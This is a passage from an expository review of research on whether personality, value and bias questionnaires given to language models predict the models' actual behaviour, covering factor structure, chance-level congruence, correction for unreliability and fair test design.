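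A claim about default personality needs either a correlation among prompts that request the same level, or a comparison of different models without personas.

### Big Five scores from 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, made the comparison between models on a large scale. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories suited language models. The original items, written for people, did not, but items adapted for language models could reach an acceptable standard. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

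Although the items were suitable, they did not produce the expected structure. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A model's score on one of these traits therefore accounts for about 85 per cent or more of the variance in another, so reporting the four separately adds very little. Differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores.

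Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. This could help explain the merger, because if some models have learned to describe themselves more favourably than others, they will score higher on several desirable traits at once. A response bias that affects several scales could have the same effect.

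These findings are compatible with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, because a model can play quiet and talkative characters yet differ very little from other models when it plays none. But Sühr and colleagues found with three older models that the human structure doesn't always appear, even across personas.

### Factor structure that arises by chance

Suppose a study does find the human structure in a model's answers. Researchers usually measure the match with *Tucker's congruence coefficient*, which compares the loadings $a_i$ found in people with the loadings $b_i$ found in the model:

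$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Identical loadings give $\varphi = 1$, but weakly related loadings can also come close to 1. If three items load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, the order is exactly reversed and $\varphi$ is still 0.97. It is high because all the loadings are positive and similar in size, which is common in questionnaires whose items are all about much the same thing.

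Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė allowed for this in their audit of 37 models that played Lithuanian employees. They shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated the coefficient to find out how high it would be by chance:

| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
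| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The work performance figure excludes seven models whose factor analysis failed. Work engagement had the highest congruence, but the evidence for work performance is much stronger because shuffling removed most of its match. A congruence of 0.86 may therefore reflect the questionnaire more than the model that answered it.

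High internal consistency can also be misleading, and response bias is not the only cause. The simulated employees answered related subscales too similarly: 67 per cent of subscale pairs failed a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with 33 per cent in people. The models may have reduced each detailed profile to a general impression, such as "hardworking", and answered every item to fit it. The researchers therefore scored each model by how close its alpha was to the human value rather than by how high it was.

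They also compared the language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that copies the distribution of answers to each item and the correlations between items. It has no access to the meaning of the questions. On a 0-to-1 scale of overall similarity to the human data, the best language model scored 0.81 and the copula scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people whom the models were imitating scored 0.89.

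Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that most of the models' similarity to people can be recovered from the questionnaire itself. The copula result shows that a high similarity score requires no understanding of the items, but it doesn't establish their conclusion alone. The copula had learned the correlations from 163 other employees, and those correlations reflect the employees as well as the questionnaire. The shuffled loadings are better evidence about the questionnaire.

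Tests of individual answers showed larger differences. A simple classifier could tell every language model's answers from people's almost perfectly. A statistical model trained on the simulated answers predicted outcomes for real employees worse, on average, than using the mean for everyone, whereas one trained on human answers explained 28 per cent of the variance.

### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

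In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, without assigning personas, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour. They treated each model as one respondent.

Reliability was moderate. Rephrasing the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 144 people. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, after which Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items. Scores on the different tests correlated as theory predicts, with correlations of 0.47 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism, and −0.37 between concern for fairness and hostile sexism.

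For each test, Jung and colleagues then chose a task in which the construct should affect what the model writes. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Scores on the sexism and racism tests correlated negatively with bias in the corresponding tasks, so models that appeared less prejudiced in the survey tended to show more bias in the tasks. The correlations for moral values were negative or weakly positive.

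A developer who used these tests to choose the least biased model could easily choose the wrong one. But the tasks also have faults, and the letters are the clearest case. The researchers counted words from five lists, such as "communal" words stereotypically associated with women, and compared the odds of those words appearing in letters for men and for women. The published communal list contains "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses either "him" or "his", so English grammar makes the woman's letter look more communal.

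Suppose "her" makes up 3 per cent of the words in letters for women, "him" makes up 0.5 per cent in letters for men, and other communal words make up 1 per cent in both. The odds ratio for communal words is then 2.7. If the ratios for the other four lists are all 1, which means no difference, the average is 1.35, and the model appears to use sexist language even though the letters differ only in their pronouns. The models' actual averages ranged from 1.42 to 1.75. The communal list probably inflated all of them, most of all for models that use many pronouns.

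Random variation between runs is a smaller problem, because the published averages and spreads imply that the letter scores have a reliability of about 0.8 over repeated runs. More runs would make the scores more precise, but they would still measure the wrong quantity.

The housing task measures a more direct harm, the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users. However, a model will show no gap if it ignores the user's race or if it chooses at random because it knows nothing about the neighbourhoods. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a gap of 0.01, while Qwen 2.5 72B had a gap of 3.21. Within families, larger models tended to have larger gaps but lower racism scores in the survey. Capability could explain both, if larger models know more about the cities and are better at recognising which survey answers are unacceptable. The gap would still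 harm users, but the negative correlation would be partly an effect of model size.

The small number of models also limits the conclusions. The behavioural comparison covered 16 models, because another could not follow the task instructions. With so few, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.5 in each direction. The encouraging results are also uncertain, because the interval for the correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism runs from about zero to 0.78.

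### Questionnaires and replies to everyday queries

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures the same constructs by survey and by behaviour. The researchers gave eight open models two questionnaires about values and two about the Big Five. For behaviour, they used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as benevolent, for example, if people who valued benevolence tended to rate it as similar to their own thinking. A model's benevolence score was the average log-probability it gave to such replies.

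A model's values ranked similarly on the two value questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.74, and the two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77. The questionnaires correlated much more weakly with reply probabilities, at 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality.

Song and colleagues suspected that the wording of questionnaire items reveals what they measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness, whereas advice on whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film night is not. When asked which construct was being measured, models usually identified it from the questionnaire items but hardly ever from replies like the film-night advice.

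The researchers then reworded the items to make it less obvious what they measured. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the original personality questionnaire, an item's trait explained 49 per cent of the variance in a model's answers. After rewording, it explained 24 per cent, and the figure fell in all eight models. For values, the figure fell from 53 to 43 per cent, a less conclusive change.

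Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of obvious wording. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the value behind each item explained 42 per cent of the variance in the base models and 61 per cent in the tuned ones when the items had their original wording. With the new wording, it explained 45 per cent in both. Models may therefore answer a standard questionnaire consistently partly because they recognise its subject. But rewording can also weaken an item, since a talkative person may not outlast everyone else in a conversation. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop comes from the new items.

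This study also helps explain why Serapio-García and colleagues found such strong effects on generated text. Song and colleagues gave the models demographic personas, such as an elderly or a left-wing person. The questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between such groups, but the reply probabilities did not. An instruction to be extremely talkative describes how to write, but with an age or political label, the model has to infer which values to express and how they would affect a reply.

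The behavioural measure again has weaknesses. The models did not write the replies, and summing log-probabilities penalises long ones, although the main gap remained when the researchers corrected for length. More seriously, a model's scores for replies expressing the same trait were no more alike than its scores for randomly grouped replies. Averaging such scores produces a noisy profile that no questionnaire could predict well.

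This objection is weaker given the human data, in which people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. The replies therefore contain some information about values and traits. But the people rated the replies, while the models only assigned probabilities to them. Asking the models to rate how well each reply matched their own views would make the comparison closer. If those ratings agreed with the questionnaires and the probabilities did not, the discrepancy would be between how the models rate replies and what probabilities they assign to them.

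### Correcting for errors in the behavioural measure

Errors in either measure reduce the correlation between them. If two measures have reliabilities of $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}.$$

If a survey has a reliability of 0.9 and a behavioural task has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as 0.31. A researcher who measures both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation from the observed one and find out whether noise explains a weak result.

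*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes this check. Its questionnaire describes typical behaviour of language models, such as adding disclaimers, so unsuitable human constructs can't explain a poor result. Each model answered every item 30 times and wrote five replies to each of 20 ordinary prompts. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these replies, and three language models rated all of them. The correlations across the 25 models were:

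| Trait | Survey and people | Survey and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Survey and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

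The most informative row is guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests. Of all the traits, people rated this one most reliably, and their ratings agreed best with those of the model judges, so the models evidently differed in how cautious they seemed. The models' descriptions of their own caution did not predict these differences. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

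Verbosity was the exception. After correction, the correlation between the survey and people's ratings rose to 0.71, but the interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Survey scores also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. If verbosity scores predict anything, it is more likely how padded the replies seem than how long they are.

Whether a survey appears valid can depend on who rates the models. Scores on the responsiveness scale correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, which would suggest the scale is fairly valid, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. This difference was just large enough to be statistically significant in a single test. One possible cause is that the same notion of a good assistant influences both how models describe themselves and how they rate others.

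Automatic word counts need the same scrutiny. The study's count of refusal phrases correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded to readers. Its author therefore did not use the count. Relying on it would have produced a correlation of 0.39 between self-described guardedness and behaviour, which would have looked like modest support for the survey.

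Correcting for unreliability does not remove errors caused by the question format. The survey's high reliability came from repeated answers to similar agreement items. The same study also asked the models to choose what to do in described situations, and their ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement items (average correlation −0.07). Some of the gap between survey scores and behaviour may therefore be due to the agreement format rather than to surveys in general, as in Hung's comparison of instruments for AI preferences.

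Survey scores sometimes match other evidence. Rozado, for example, found that chat models lean left on average both on political orientation tests and in measures of their open-ended text.

### What a fair test would hold constant

When a survey and a behavioural task give conflicting results, researchers need to know which one failed. A fair test therefore uses the same model version, system prompt, language, persona (or lack of one) and subject for both. For example, researchers should compare a model's support for government licensing of powerful AI models with its advice about such licensing, not with its general sympathy for government. If the survey forces a choice but the advice task allows a refusal, researchers should record refusals separately, or they may mistake a difference in willingness to answer for a difference in attitude.

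The test should include at least two behavioural tasks, such as writing a policy memo and commenting on a draft law. If the two tasks correlate at 0.6 across models but the survey correlates with each at only 0.1, the survey is more likely than the tasks to be the cause of the weak correlations. If the two tasks also correlate at only 0.1, they may be too noisy, or the models may have no general attitude that affects both. Repeating each task with new prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because noise would also make a model's results on the same task inconsistent.

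Researchers also need to check that the tasks can detect an attitude. They can instruct a model to favour regulation in one condition and oppose it in another. If the survey score changes but the memos do not, either the task is insensitive or the instruction affects only the survey answers. Reading the memos may show which explanation is right. In any case, people should rate a sample of the memos without knowing the model, the condition or the survey score. Once both measures respond to the instruction, researchers can remove it and test whether the models' default survey scores predict their default behaviour. Comparing models of similar capability reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of size for an effect of attitude.

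The group in the invented survey has only one model, so it can't calculate correlations across models, but it can compare statements. It could ask the model to write a neutral memo on the subject of each of the twenty statements, then have people rate how far each memo supports regulation. If the memos are most favourable on the same subjects as the recoded survey answers, the survey predicts which rules the model will support in its writing. If all twenty memos are mildly favourable, the overall score of 3.9 may still describe the model's general lean, but the answers to individual statements would not help predict what it writes about a particular subject, such as licences.
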